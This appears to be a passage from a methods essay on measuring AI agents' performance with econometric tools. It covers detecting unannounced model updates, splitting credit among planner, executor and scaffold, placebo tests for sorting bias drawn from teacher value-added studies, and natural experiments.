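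Stamps have to rely partly on what the provider reports. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers let an outsider verify that the model it served was the one it had evaluated. Replicate, a hosting company, came closest by identifying each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from its files. But any kind of stamp can fail to reveal a server fault, such as those that caused the 2025 bugs.

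Treating every new stamp as a new agent would also leave too little data on each one. Claude Code's version number, for example, went from 2.1.101 on April 10 to 2.1.116 on April 20. It makes more sense to treat a new stamp as a possible break and use the weighting formula, with a small $\tau$ for routine releases and a large $\tau$ for a new model.

### Break tests

A break test checks for change directly by giving the agent or model the same inputs at different times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap version that sends a model the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over many requests. It can detect a single step of additional training, and hourly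 checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model endpoints (a model as served by one provider) for more than four months. They flagged 37 likely changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, and none occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, though two said they couldn't share details.

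Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return the probabilities this test needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers an alternative that uses only the model's output. The method searches for inputs where the model is close to switching between answers, because even a small change to the model is likely to alter its output on them.

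Both tests can show that something changed, but not whether the agent got better or worse at its work. They would also have missed the Claude Code problems of 2026, because Anthropic's model and its API were unaffected. Detecting such problems requires running the whole agent, including its scaffold and instructions, on a fixed set of tasks.

Detecting a small decline takes many tasks. Anthropic spent several weeks testing an instruction to write shorter responses and found no decline, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. If the old and new versions get the same result on 85% of tasks, a company would have to run both on about 1,300 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop at the usual 5% significance threshold. It should also run the old version twice to see how often an unchanged agent's results differ between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting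 Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% from an early comparison of GPT models.

Logs of how the agent works may reveal a change sooner than success rates do. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching before making changes to editing straight away. The pattern fits the faults that Anthropic later described, but logs of ordinary work can also change because users bring different tasks.

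The best time for a break test is before an update reaches users. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block a model update until it meets the customer's standards for performance and safety. Blocking an update is possible only if the customer can keep using the old version in the meantime.

### Time-weighted averages

When nobody knows the date of a change, an analyst can give recent tasks more weight. A common rule halves a task's weight each time a fixed period, the half-life, passes. Suppose an agent with a long record does 100 tasks a week, and an unannounced update raises its success rate from 60% to 80%.

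| Half-life | Standard error before the update | Average score four weeks after it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.4 points | 70% |
| 1 week | 2.8 points | 79% |

With the shorter half-life, the score catches up much faster after a change but is twice as noisy in weeks when nothing changes, so no single half-life suits both a stable agent and one that has just changed.

Chetty and colleagues estimate the weights, which avoids guessing a half-life, but for agents the weights should depend on updates as well as time. With enough agents and releases, an analyst could measure how well earlier results predict later ones when zero, one or two updates separate them. The correlation between earlier and later results from the same version would show how much gradual changes matter, such as accumulating memory or users learning to write better instructions.

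## Separating one agent from its teammates

Many workflows pass a task through several agents, and the log records only their joint result. For example, one agent (the planner) may break a task into steps that another (the executor) carries out. A planner that usually works with a strong executor will have a high success rate even if its plans are ordinary. Adjusting for task difficulty doesn't solve this problem, because two planners can receive equally hard tasks and still work with executors of very different ability.

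### One effect for each member

Labour economists have the same problem with wages. A highly paid worker may be unusually productive, or may work for a firm that pays everyone well. In 1999, John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis proposed a model with one effect for each worker and one for each firm, which Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, describe and improve on. With planners in place of workers and executors in place of firms, it becomes

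$$Y_i = \alpha_p + \psi_e + \beta X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the effect of the planner that worked on task $i$, $\psi_e$ is the effect of the executor, and the other terms are task characteristics and noise, as before. The model is additive, so switching to a better executor raises every planner's success rate by the same number of points.

The estimates come from agents that change partners. Suppose planner 1 succeeds on 70% of tasks with executor 1 and on 60% of similar tasks with executor 2. Executor 1 is then 10 points better than executor 2. If planner 2 succeeds on 50% of them with executor 2, planner 1 is 10 points better than planner 2. The model also predicts that planner 2 would succeed on 60% with executor 1, although nobody has tried that pair.

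If a planner and an executor always work together, their individual contributions can't be separated. If they succeed on 80% of tasks, the planner may be excellent and the executor mediocre, or the other way round, and observing the same pair on more tasks won't show which.

Even when partners change often, the model can compare planners only with other planners and executors only with other executors. Adding 10 points to every planner's effect and subtracting 10 from every executor's would leave every predicted success rate unchanged. The data therefore can't show how much of a 70% success rate comes from planning and how much from execution.

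Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, avoids this problem for economists' publications and inventors' patents because some people also work alone. An economist's solo papers can be used to estimate that person's effect. Their joint papers with a second economist can then be used to estimate the second one's effect, and so on from one co-author to the next. A planner alone rarely produces anything to score, though an executor can often attempt a task without a planner.

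Bonhomme's method allows strong members to team up with each other, but it assumes that people don't choose teams using advance knowledge of luck or other unrecorded factors that will affect the result. Users may violate a similar assumption when they change agents after disappointing results. Suppose two executors both succeed on 70% of tasks, and each team starts with executor 1 but switches to executor 2 if fewer than 6 of its first 10 tasks succeed. The teams that switch will average about 46% success before the change and about 70% after it. Since only these teams have worked with both executors, the model will wrongly estimate that executor 2 is about 24 points better.

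### Too few links

The model can compare two planners if a chain of shared partners links them. Even if planner 1 and planner 3 have never worked with the same executor, the model can estimate the difference between them if each has shared an executor with planner 2. If planner 3 works only with executors that no other planner uses, the model cannot compare it with the others.

A chain can also be too weak to be useful. Suppose planner 1 does 500 tasks with executor 1, planner 2 does 500 with executor 2, and the only link between the pairs is 20 tasks that planner 1 did with executor 2. At a success rate of around 70%, the estimated difference between the planners has a standard error of 10.4 percentage points. Giving each regular pair 5,000 tasks would lower it only to 10.3, while raising the number of linking tasks from 20 to 200 would lower it to 3.8.

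Luck on those 20 tasks affects both comparisons, in opposite directions. If planner 1 happened to do well on them, it and executor 2 both look better than they are, and executor 1 seems weaker by comparison. An overrated planner's regular partners therefore tend to be underrated.

Economists call the resulting errors "limited mobility bias". Kline and colleagues measured them using wage records from the Veneto region of Italy, where about 21% of workers changed firms between 1999 and 2001. Differences between firms accounted for about 20% of the variation in wages with the original method and 13% after correction. The original method also produced slightly negative correlations between worker effects and firm effects for both younger and older workers. After correction, the correlations were positive, at 0.21 for younger workers and 0.27 for older ones.

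The correction predicts each wage from a model fitted without that wage, uses the prediction errors to estimate the noise, and subtracts that noise from the estimated variance. It requires every firm to stay linked to the others if any one worker who changed firms is removed from the data. Meeting this requirement meant dropping roughly half the firms.

The correction improves the estimate of how much firms differ, but it doesn't make any one firm's estimate more precise. *Gender Differences in Comparative Advantage Matches* (2024) points out that limited mobility bias doesn't directly appear in the individual firm effects. For agents, the corrected variance would show how far to shrink the scores. Without the correction, an analyst would shrink them too little.

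*Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) describes an alternative that treats the effects as draws from a common distribution. This method avoids limited mobility bias and can use the whole network, but it shrinks every effect toward the overall average.

### When the partner changes the answer

An additive model can fail even with plenty of links. Suppose two planners each do many similar tasks with both executors, with these success rates:

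| | Executor 1 | Executor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Planner 2 | 60% | 55% |

Planner 1 is 30 points better than planner 2 with executor 1, but 5 points worse with executor 2. Perhaps planner 1 writes brief plans that only executor 1 can follow. When one team member's value depends on another in this way, economists call it complementarity.

If all four pairs do the same number of tasks, the additive model puts planner 1 ahead by 12.5 points, which is wrong for both executors. More generally, if both planners work with executor 1 on a share $s$ of their tasks, planner 1's average lead in points is

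$$30s - 5(1-s) = 35s - 5$$

Planner 1 is better on average than the other planner if executor 1 does more than a seventh of the work, and worse if executor 1 does less. If executor 1 does 10% of the work, planner 1 scores 1.5 points lower. The difference between the planners can therefore change sign when a router starts using a different executor, even if neither planner changes.

Complementarity sometimes disappears when success is measured on another scale. A better executor can't add 10 points to the success rate of a planner that already succeeds 95% of the time, so effects that don't add up in percentage points may add up in log-odds. Changing the scale can't remove the complementarity here, because which planner does better depends on the executor, and that remains true on any scale that preserves the order of success rates.

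The failure is harder to notice if the log is missing one pair. Suppose nobody has tried planner 1 with executor 1. The additive model fits the other three success rates perfectly and predicts 50 + 60 − 55 = 55% for the missing pair. A company that trusted this prediction would have little reason to try the pair, even though it would succeed 90% of the time.

The right measure of planner 1's contribution depends on the decision being made. A company committed to executor 2 should treat it as −5 points. A company free to choose both agents should compare the planners when each is paired with its best executor, which gives planner 1 a lead of 30 points (90% to 60%). If executors are assigned by availability, the relevant figure is the average difference between the planners over the expected mix of executors.

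Dividing credit between the vendors is harder. Planner 1's vendor could claim 30 points, because replacing planner 1 would lower the success rate from 90% to 60%. Executor 1's vendor could claim 40, because replacing executor 1 would lower it to 50%. But the pair is only 35 points better than planner 2 with executor 2, which is half the total the vendors could claim. Shapley values, which a later section covers, are one way to divide those 35 points.

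Complementarity also occurs in real teams. Bonhomme sorts people into a small number of types and estimates the output of each combination of types, which takes much less data than estimating it for every pair of people. The results suggest that highly productive economists produce more together than an additive model would predict, and likewise for inventors. But the method requires further assumptions about how teams form.

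A team's results also depend on how its members work together. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 28,568 workflows for solving logic and arithmetic puzzles, all using agents built on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. Workflows in which agents took turns adding to a shared document scored 0.135 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those in which agents debated. More specific prompts and better routing of information between agents were associated with a gain of 0.118. An automated search designed these workflows, so they may also have differed in other ways. Still, a statistical model that includes effects only for individual members would wrongly attribute such gains to whichever agents were in the better workflows.

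### Models and scaffolds

The same questions arise within a single agent, because its model and scaffold jointly produce the result. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) studied 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The runs covered 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Few of the possible combinations were present, but nine models appeared on every benchmark and one scaffold appeared on eight, which linked most of the results.

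Their statistical model splits the log-odds of success into effects of the task, the model and the scaffold, plus an effect for each pair of these. The model–scaffold effect measures complementarity, since it is high when a model does better in a scaffold than the separate effects of the two would predict. With $T$ tasks and $S$ scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{task}}/T + V_{\text{scaffold}}/S + V_{\text{noise}}/(TS)}$$

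where $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance of lasting differences between models, $V_{\text{task}}$ is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and $V_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance of the remaining noise.

Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms in the denominator but leaves $V_{\text{scaffold}}/S$ unchanged. If $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ is as large as $V_{\text{model}}$, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold, however many tasks the models attempt. The limit rises to 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.8 with four.

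For complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold), differences in the scaffold and in how well the model fits it count as real differences, not as error. Reliability is therefore much higher for complete systems (0.935 to 0.994 across the nine benchmarks) than for the underlying models (0.148 to 0.841). The table gives six of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Complete systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
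|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software issues) | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

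An unlimited number of tasks would add at most 0.097 (on τ-bench Airline) and almost nothing on the last three benchmarks in the table. A company buying a complete agent can therefore rely on these rankings for similar tasks, but they are often unreliable for choosing a model to use in the company's own scaffold.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the ranking of models under one scaffold would match the ranking under another, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web, for example, runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

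Some benchmarks also have very few links. On USACO, 13 models formed only 14 combinations with two scaffolds, so only one model can have run in both. The estimate of 0.375 for that benchmark must therefore depend heavily on the statistical model's prior assumptions. Reliability also depends on which models are compared, since nearly equal models are hard to rank on any benchmark.

The scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score much. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. For example, one scaffold might be better at searching a large codebase and another at recovering from failed commands. A router that assigns tasks based only on each agent's model would not account for such differences.

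They tested whether their estimated model effects carry over to new settings by comparing them with results on four outside benchmarks. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.789 for rankings based on the model effects and 0.463 for rankings based on simple average scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, and all four intervals for the difference included zero.

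Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks to rank models across many kinds of work. They estimate that using all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. To rank models separately from their scaffolds, an evaluator should run the same models in several scaffolds.

### Rotating people through teams

Researchers who study human teams can choose who works with whom. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) first tested people alone on memory, pattern recognition and finding the maximum of an unknown function. They then randomly assigned these people to groups of three, which did similar tasks together. Each person was scheduled to work in four different groups over two visits, and the final sample had 255 people and 343 groups.

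The analysis predicts each group's score from its members' solo scores, then averages how far each person's groups scored above or below their predictions. One round of random groups wouldn't be enough, because when a group scores above its prediction, any of its three members could be responsible, or the three may have worked well together. If one person's groups keep scoring above their predictions as the other members change, that person is probably the reason.

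Weidmann and Deming found that, after adjusting for solo skill, being one standard deviation better as a "team player" raised a group's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% as large as the effect of solo skill at the task. This estimate isolates the contribution that solo tests don't measure. Without the adjustment, the effect was 0.24 standard deviations. That is the total effect of getting a better teammate, so it is the relevant estimate for choosing whom to add to a team.

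Team players scored higher on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, but not on an IQ test. Individual team-player scores were noisy because each person was in only four groups. On a fourth task, which the researchers had kept out of the calculation, groups with higher average team-player scores did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.185).

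Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) extended the method to managers, assigning each at random to several teams and adjusting for people's skills. They define a good manager as one who consistently causes teams to produce more. The same design would suit a planner or any other agent that directs others, and rotating agents is much cheaper than bringing people back to a laboratory.

Rotation estimates an agent's average contribution across the partners in the pool. In the planner example, equal rotation would correctly show that planner 1 is 12.5 points better on average, but a company would have to look at each pair to discover that planner 1 should never work with executor 2. Measuring each pair takes far more data. With ten planners, ten executors and 5,000 tasks, each planner does 500 tasks but each pair does only 50, so the result for a pair is about three times as noisy as a planner's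 average.

### Skill at working with AI

An agent's partner is often a person, and people differ in how much they benefit from AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data on 667 people using an item response model, which predicts success from a person's ability and the difficulty of the question. They estimated two abilities for each person, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with AI. Estimating both requires results from people working alone and with AI, adjusted for question difficulty.

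Working well alone and working well with AI turned out to be distinct abilities. People who were better at inferring what others think and know did better with AI, but not when working alone. Adjusting an agent's score for its users' solo skill, such as their results on a coding test, would therefore miss part of what those users contribute.

Suppose users who are good at working with AI have a success rate 10 percentage points higher than other users, whichever agent they use. If they make up 80% of agent A's users and 30% of agent B's, A's raw success rate will be 5 points higher even if the two agents are equally good and all the users are equally skilled when working alone.

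Riedl and Weidmann also report that, compared with working without AI, people performed 29 percentage points better with GPT-4o and 23 points better with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. If the users and questions were comparable, GPT-4o contributed only 6 points more than the smaller model.

In deployment, the best evidence for separating users' effects on outcomes from agents' effects comes from people who use more than one agent. Such people may be scarce, just as most repositories in Russo's study had pull requests from only one product. An additive model also assumes that a skilled user is equally skilled with every agent. Someone who has spent months learning how one agent interprets instructions may at first do worse with a better one, so a comparison made in the week after a switch could wrongly favour the old agent.

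## Placebo tests for sorting bias

An analyst who adjusts for difficult tasks or strong teammates can't check directly whether the log contains everything that affected how tasks were assigned. A placebo test checks this indirectly by estimating an agent's "effect" on something the agent can't have influenced, such as how long a bug report had been open before the agent received it. If one agent's reports had been open for three weeks on average and another's for two days, neither agent caused the difference, so either they received different kinds of task or the difference is noise.

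### Fifth-grade teachers and fourth-grade learning

The best-known test of this kind is in Rothstein's *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), which uses the fact that future teachers can't influence what pupils have already learned. *Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation* (Rothstein, 2009) repeats the test and estimates the bias that sorting implies, using data on pupils who were in fifth grade in North Carolina in 2000–01.

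The simplest value-added model credits each teacher with their pupils' average gain in test scores over the year. Rothstein fitted this model to the fifth-grade reading gains of 49,235 pupils taught by 2,733 teachers, comparing teachers only within the same school. He then replaced those gains with the same pupils' gains from earlier grades.

| Gains made in | Spread of fifth-grade teachers' apparent effects |
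|---|---|
| Fifth grade | 0.107 |
| Fourth grade | 0.080 |
| Third grade | 0.097 |

The spread is the standard deviation across teachers, after subtracting sampling noise, measured in standard deviations of pupils' third-grade scores. Teachers' apparent effects in the year before they taught their pupils were three quarters as large as those in the year they taught them.

This matters because gains tend to reverse. A pupil whose fourth-grade gain was one standard deviation above average can expect a fifth-grade gain about 0.4 standard deviations below average, so a teacher who receives many such pupils will look bad. Consistent with this, teachers with high apparent effects on fourth-grade gains tended to have low apparent effects on fifth-grade gains (a correlation of −0.35).

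A teacher's apparent effects on third-grade and fourth-grade gains had a correlation of −0.36. The two effects should be almost identical if schools simply put fast learners together every year. Rothstein concludes that schools respond to each year's results, so giving each pupil a fixed growth rate in the model would not remove the bias.

To estimate the size of the bias, Rothstein first assumes that schools assign pupils using only information in the data, such as past scores and learning disabilities. In the simple gains model, the variance of the bias is then 53% of the variance of teachers' true effects. It falls to 13% if the model adjusts for last year's reading score and to 3% if it adjusts for three earlier reading scores. The failed placebo test is therefore a much more serious problem for the gains model than for models with better controls. But principals and parents probably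 know more about pupils than the data show, and Rothstein finds that if they use that knowledge to influence assignments, even the best feasible models could be substantially biased.

### How an unbiased score can fail

*Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"* (Goldhaber and Chaplin) found that the Rothstein test produces large "effects" of future teachers even when pupils are randomly assigned to classrooms. *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models* (Kinsler, 2012) showed that the test performs poorly in small samples. *Using Lagged Outcomes to Evaluate Bias in Value-Added Models* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2016) gives two reasons why tests on past outcomes can mislead.

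One reason a placebo test can wrongly indicate sorting is that the same event can affect both a teacher's value-added, which analysts estimate from test scores, and the placebo outcome, here pupils' past gains. Suppose a school has an honours track, and the 1995 state tests happen to suit its curriculum. Scores rise in every grade of the track, so the sixth-grade teachers look better than they are and the fifth-graders show large gains. In 1996 those fifth-graders move up to the same sixth-grade teachers. Teachers with high estimated value-added now have pupils with high past gains, although nobody assigned pupils by their gains.

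Chetty and colleagues simulated such a school. Pupils differed in ability between teachers, but the gains model handled that correctly and its scores had no forecast bias. A regression of pupils' past gains on their current teachers' scores should then have given a coefficient of zero, but it gave 0.7. With $\phi_t$ as the shock to a track in year $t$, $\hat\mu$ as a teacher's score and $w$ as the shrinkage weight, the coefficient is

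$$b = \frac{w\,\text{Var}(\phi_t-\phi_{t-1})}{\text{Var}(\hat\mu)}$$

which depends on the shocks and not on any sorting by gains. When the simulation used teachers' true effects instead of their estimated scores, the coefficient was zero.

The other reason is that more data often doesn't reduce the noise. A larger school district has more teachers, but each has only a few dozen pupils a year, so the test result still depends on how the analyst models the noise. Using different years for the scores and the placebo solves the problem if each shock lasts one year, but not if shocks persist. In simulations where schools sorted pupils by growth, the placebo estimate and the true forecast bias moved in opposite directions as the sorting changed.

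The North Carolina schools may still have assigned pupils non-randomly. Chetty and colleagues also found small but statistically significant grouping of pupils by past gains in the district they studied. They argue that the size of a placebo effect is a poor guide to the size of the bias, which they would rather measure with randomized experiments.

### Parents' tax records

A shock, such as a test that suited the honours curriculum, can affect both a pupil's past test score and a teacher's score, but it doesn't affect a parent's income. Chetty and colleagues linked pupils to their parents' tax records, which no value-added model had used, and took from them household income, marital status, home ownership, retirement saving and the mother's age at the child's birth.

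They first removed the part of parents' characteristics that the model's existing controls could predict. They then used the remainder to predict pupils' test scores, and regressed those predictions on teachers' value-added. Using predicted scores weights each difference between parents by how much it affects results. The estimated forecast bias from leaving out parents' characteristics was 0.2%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.3%.

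However, this check could detect only a limited amount of bias. Past scores already capture much of the influence of family background, so the forecast bias would have been only 14.9% even if the remaining differences between parents had correlated perfectly with teachers' scores. The actual correlation was 0.014. A similar check using test scores from two years earlier could have revealed a bias of up to 60.1%, and the estimate was 2.2%, though shared shocks can also affect past scores. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that schools could still sort pupils on something unrelated to either measure, so they also studied staff turnover.

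### Teachers who seem to make children taller

*Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) applied ordinary value-added models to the heights of New York City fourth- and fifth-graders. A fourth-grade teacher one standard deviation above average appeared to add about 0.22 standard deviations to pupils' height, or roughly two thirds of an inch. The equivalent effect on mathematics scores was 0.29 standard deviations.

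Sorting explains little of teachers' apparent "effects" on height. In fourth grade, 65% of schools grouped pupils into classes by past mathematics scores, but only 10% did so by height. If tall or fast-growing children kept going to the same teachers, a teacher's height "effect" in one year would predict the next year's, but it didn't. For teachers' mathematics effects, the correlation between years was 0.44 to 0.59.

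Bitler and colleagues next shuffled pupils among teachers at random 499 times. The shuffled data still produced teacher effects on height, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Chance differences between individual children can explain effects of that size, but not the much larger 0.22 in the unshuffled data. Something must have affected whole classes, perhaps errors in how a school measured one class in one year.

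The usual models don't separate such class-wide shocks from the teacher's effect. When Bitler and colleagues used models that separate one-year class shocks from lasting teacher effects, the standard deviation of the estimated teacher effects fell to zero for height but remained between 0.09 and 0.20 for mathematics and reading. Those models require several years of classes per teacher, and school districts rarely use them for evaluations.

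### A placebo test for agents

For agents, the analyst replaces the outcome in the value-added equation with something fixed before assignment:

$$Z_i = \gamma X_i + \pi_j + e_i$$

$Z_i$ is the placebo for task $i$, $X_i$ contains everything the agent's score adjusts for, and $\pi_j$ is the apparent effect on the placebo of agent $j$, which did the task later. If the adjustment has removed the sorting related to $Z$, the values of $\pi_j$ should differ only by noise. The placebo can't be one of the controls in $X_i$, because the regression would then fit it perfectly and the test would always pass.

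| Placebo | What can spoil it |
|---|---|
| Time the task had been open | Counting days after assignment |
| Length of the task's text | Using a prompt that the user wrote after choosing the agent |
| Human time estimate | Revisions made after the agent got stuck |
| A reference agent's result | Server faults that also affected the deployed agents |

The second row is easy to get wrong because the prompt can differ even when the task is the same. A user may write three careful paragraphs for an agent they distrust and one line for an agent they trust. The customer's original report is a better choice than the prompt.

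The earlier example of agents C and D shows how the test works. Users gave D most of the severe tasks, but this wasn't visible in the log. The reference agent would solve 74% of C's tasks and 26% of D's. Neither C nor D can have caused this 48-point gap, so the test has detected the sorting.

The analyst can then convert the gap into an estimate of the bias, as Chetty and colleagues did with parents' characteristics. C and D each do about 27 points better on tasks that the reference agent solved than on tasks it failed. Multiplying this gap of 0.48 by 27 points gives an estimated bias of 13 points. The true bias is 24 points (C's apparent lead of 19 plus D's real lead of 5). The placebo test clearly detects the sorting but captures only about half of the bias, because the reference agent measures severity imperfectly.

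After adding the reference agent's result to the adjustment, the analyst needs a new placebo. A second reference agent with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would work. Among the tasks the first agent solved, the second would solve 88% of C's and 65% of D's, which would show that the adjustment is still incomplete.

Comparing a placebo across agents' identities avoids one of the problems in the teacher studies, because the log records which agent did each task and identity doesn't have to be estimated. Noise shared within batches is still a problem. Suppose a company randomly assigns whole batches of 40 tasks to ten agents, five batches each. The standard deviation of time estimates is 1.5 doublings within a batch, and the standard deviation of batch averages is 0.5 doublings. The agents' average estimates will then typically differ from the overall average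 by about 0.25 doublings. A standard test that treats all the tasks as independent would put this difference at only 0.11 doublings, so it would wrongly detect sorting more than 90% of the time.

The analyst can get a better benchmark by shuffling the agents' names among whole batches many times and recalculating the gaps each time. Shuffling individual tasks would break up the batches and understate the noise, much as shuffling individual pupils removed the class-wide shocks in the height study. If users choose an agent separately for each task within a batch, the analyst can instead compare agents and shuffle names within each batch.

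### Fixed before which step?

Russo's study of pull requests included a placebo test. In the records used for the test, the share of variation in resolution time that was between repositories was 0.14 higher for agents' pull requests than for people's. If repositories' review practices caused this gap, there should be no similar gap in the size of pull requests, because the author sets the size before review starts. But Russo found a gap of 0.10 in the number of changed lines (95% interval 0.05 to 0.15) and 0.09 in the number of changed files. Part of the gap in resolution time may therefore come from differences that existed before review. Russo did not test whether the gap in resolution time is larger than the gap in size.

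Pull request size is a suitable placebo for review, but not for the assignment of tasks to agents. An agent that writes verbose code will open larger pull requests than another agent would on the same tasks, so a difference in size could come from the agent rather than the tasks. A placebo must be fixed before the step the analyst wants to test. In a workflow with a planner and an executor, the length of the plan can help test whether some executors receive more complicated plans, but not whether some planners receive more complicated tasks.

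### What a failure or a pass supports

If the gaps in a placebo are larger than batch noise can explain, the agents received different tasks even after the adjustment. Whether this biased their scores depends on whether the placebo is related to success. Bugs with longer reports may be no harder to fix, and then a gap in text length does little harm by itself, though it is a reason to look for other differences. If the placebo does predict success, the analyst should add it to the adjustment and distrust any lead smaller than the estimated bias. This correction doesn't guarantee the right ranking, since C would still lead D by 6 points.

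Passing a placebo test is informative only if the test could have detected a bias large enough to matter. Suppose agent G leads agent H by 10 points, and the time estimates for H's tasks are 0.05 doublings longer on average, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.15. At METR's average slope, an extra 0.15 doublings, the top of that interval, would lower a 50% success rate by about 2 points, so differences in estimated time can't explain much of G's lead. If G led by only 2 points, they could explain all of it.

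Even when the estimate is precise, passing the placebo test can rule out sorting only on the kinds of difficulty that the placebo reflects. For example, users might give H the bugs with worrying crash logs, while time estimates made before anyone opened those logs are the same for both agents. The test would pass, but G's lead could still come entirely from easier work. Ruling that out requires tasks that were assigned independently of users' judgment.

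## Natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event outside the analyst's control that changes which agent does which task for reasons unrelated to difficulty. For example, a provider's servers might fail, so that a backup agent does every task for three hours, whichever agent users would have picked. If agents' scores are right, they should predict how much outcomes change when one agent replaces another. Economists have checked the scores of teachers, schools and hospitals in this way.

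### When teachers come and go

Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes of equal size, and a new teacher takes over one of them. The new teacher's value-added score is higher than the old teacher's by 0.3 standard deviations of pupils' test results. If the scores are right, the average result for the whole grade should rise by 0.1 standard deviations from one year to the next.

Chetty and colleagues did this for nearly 60,000 year-to-year changes in a district that they did not name, but which was New York City. Their regression is

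$$\Delta A_{sgt} = a + \lambda\,\Delta Q_{sgt} + e_{sgt}$$

where $\Delta A_{sgt}$ is the change in the average test result of grade $g$ in school $s$ between years $t-1$ and $t$, and $\Delta Q_{sgt}$ is the change in the average score of that grade's teachers. As before, $\lambda$ is the share of the predicted difference that proves real, and forecast bias is $1-\lambda$.

Comparing whole grades keeps sorting within a school from biasing the test. If the principal gives the new teacher the strongest pupils, the other two classes become weaker, but the grade's average doesn't change. The teachers' scores also have to come from years other than the two in the comparison. Otherwise one lucky class would raise both its teacher's score and the grade's results, and the score would seem to predict results it was partly calculated from.

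Staff changed often enough to make the test precise. From one year to the next, 30% of teachers moved to a different grade in the same school, 6% moved to another school in the district and 6% left. The estimate of $\lambda$ was 0.974, which puts the full model's forecast bias at 2.6% (at most 9.1%). Earlier experiments that randomly assigned pupils to teachers were too small to rule out a large bias, in some cases up to 50%.

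Unlike in a true experiment, this precision depends on assuming that changes in a grade's staff are unrelated to changes in anything else that affects its results, including the pupils. Chetty and colleagues find this plausible over a single year, because few families will move house over one teacher, and teachers often move for reasons such as maternity leave or a spouse's new job. The assumption would fail if an improving neighbourhood brought a school better teachers and better-prepared pupils at the same time. However, $\lambda$ hardly changed (0.957) when the researchers compared only grades and subjects within the same school and year. In middle schools, where maths and English have different teachers, changes in the staff of one subject were not significantly related to results in the other.

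They also found that when a teacher with a score in the top 5% joined a grade, the grade's results rose by 0.042 standard deviations. The same pupils' results from the year before were 0.008 higher than the previous cohort's, so about 0.035 of the rise happened in the new teacher's grade, close to the 0.042 that the scores predicted. The evidence from departures was less clear because results were already declining in the schools that top teachers left, which suggests that some departures were not accidental. Even so, results in the teacher's own grade dropped sharply relative to the pupils' earlier results.

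### The dispute over missing teachers

In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, a comment on this work, Rothstein (2017) repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got a similar $\lambda$ of 1.03. Rothstein then ran a placebo test on pupils' results from the year before. Changes in fifth-grade staff, for example, should not predict changes in the pupils' fourth-grade results, but they did, with a coefficient of 0.144. Researchers found the same pattern in New York and Los Angeles.

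Rothstein attributes much of the problem to missing data. Chetty and colleagues left some teachers and their pupils out of the grade averages because those teachers appeared in the records for only one year, which left no other years from which to calculate a score. When a class is missing, the grade's average depends on which pupils were in that class, so sorting within the school can affect the test again.

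Rothstein therefore put the missing classes back and gave their teachers the average score of zero. This lowered $\lambda$ from 1.03 to 0.90, and adjusting for pupils' earlier results lowered it to 0.86. Rothstein's preferred estimate is about 0.85, a forecast bias of 15%.

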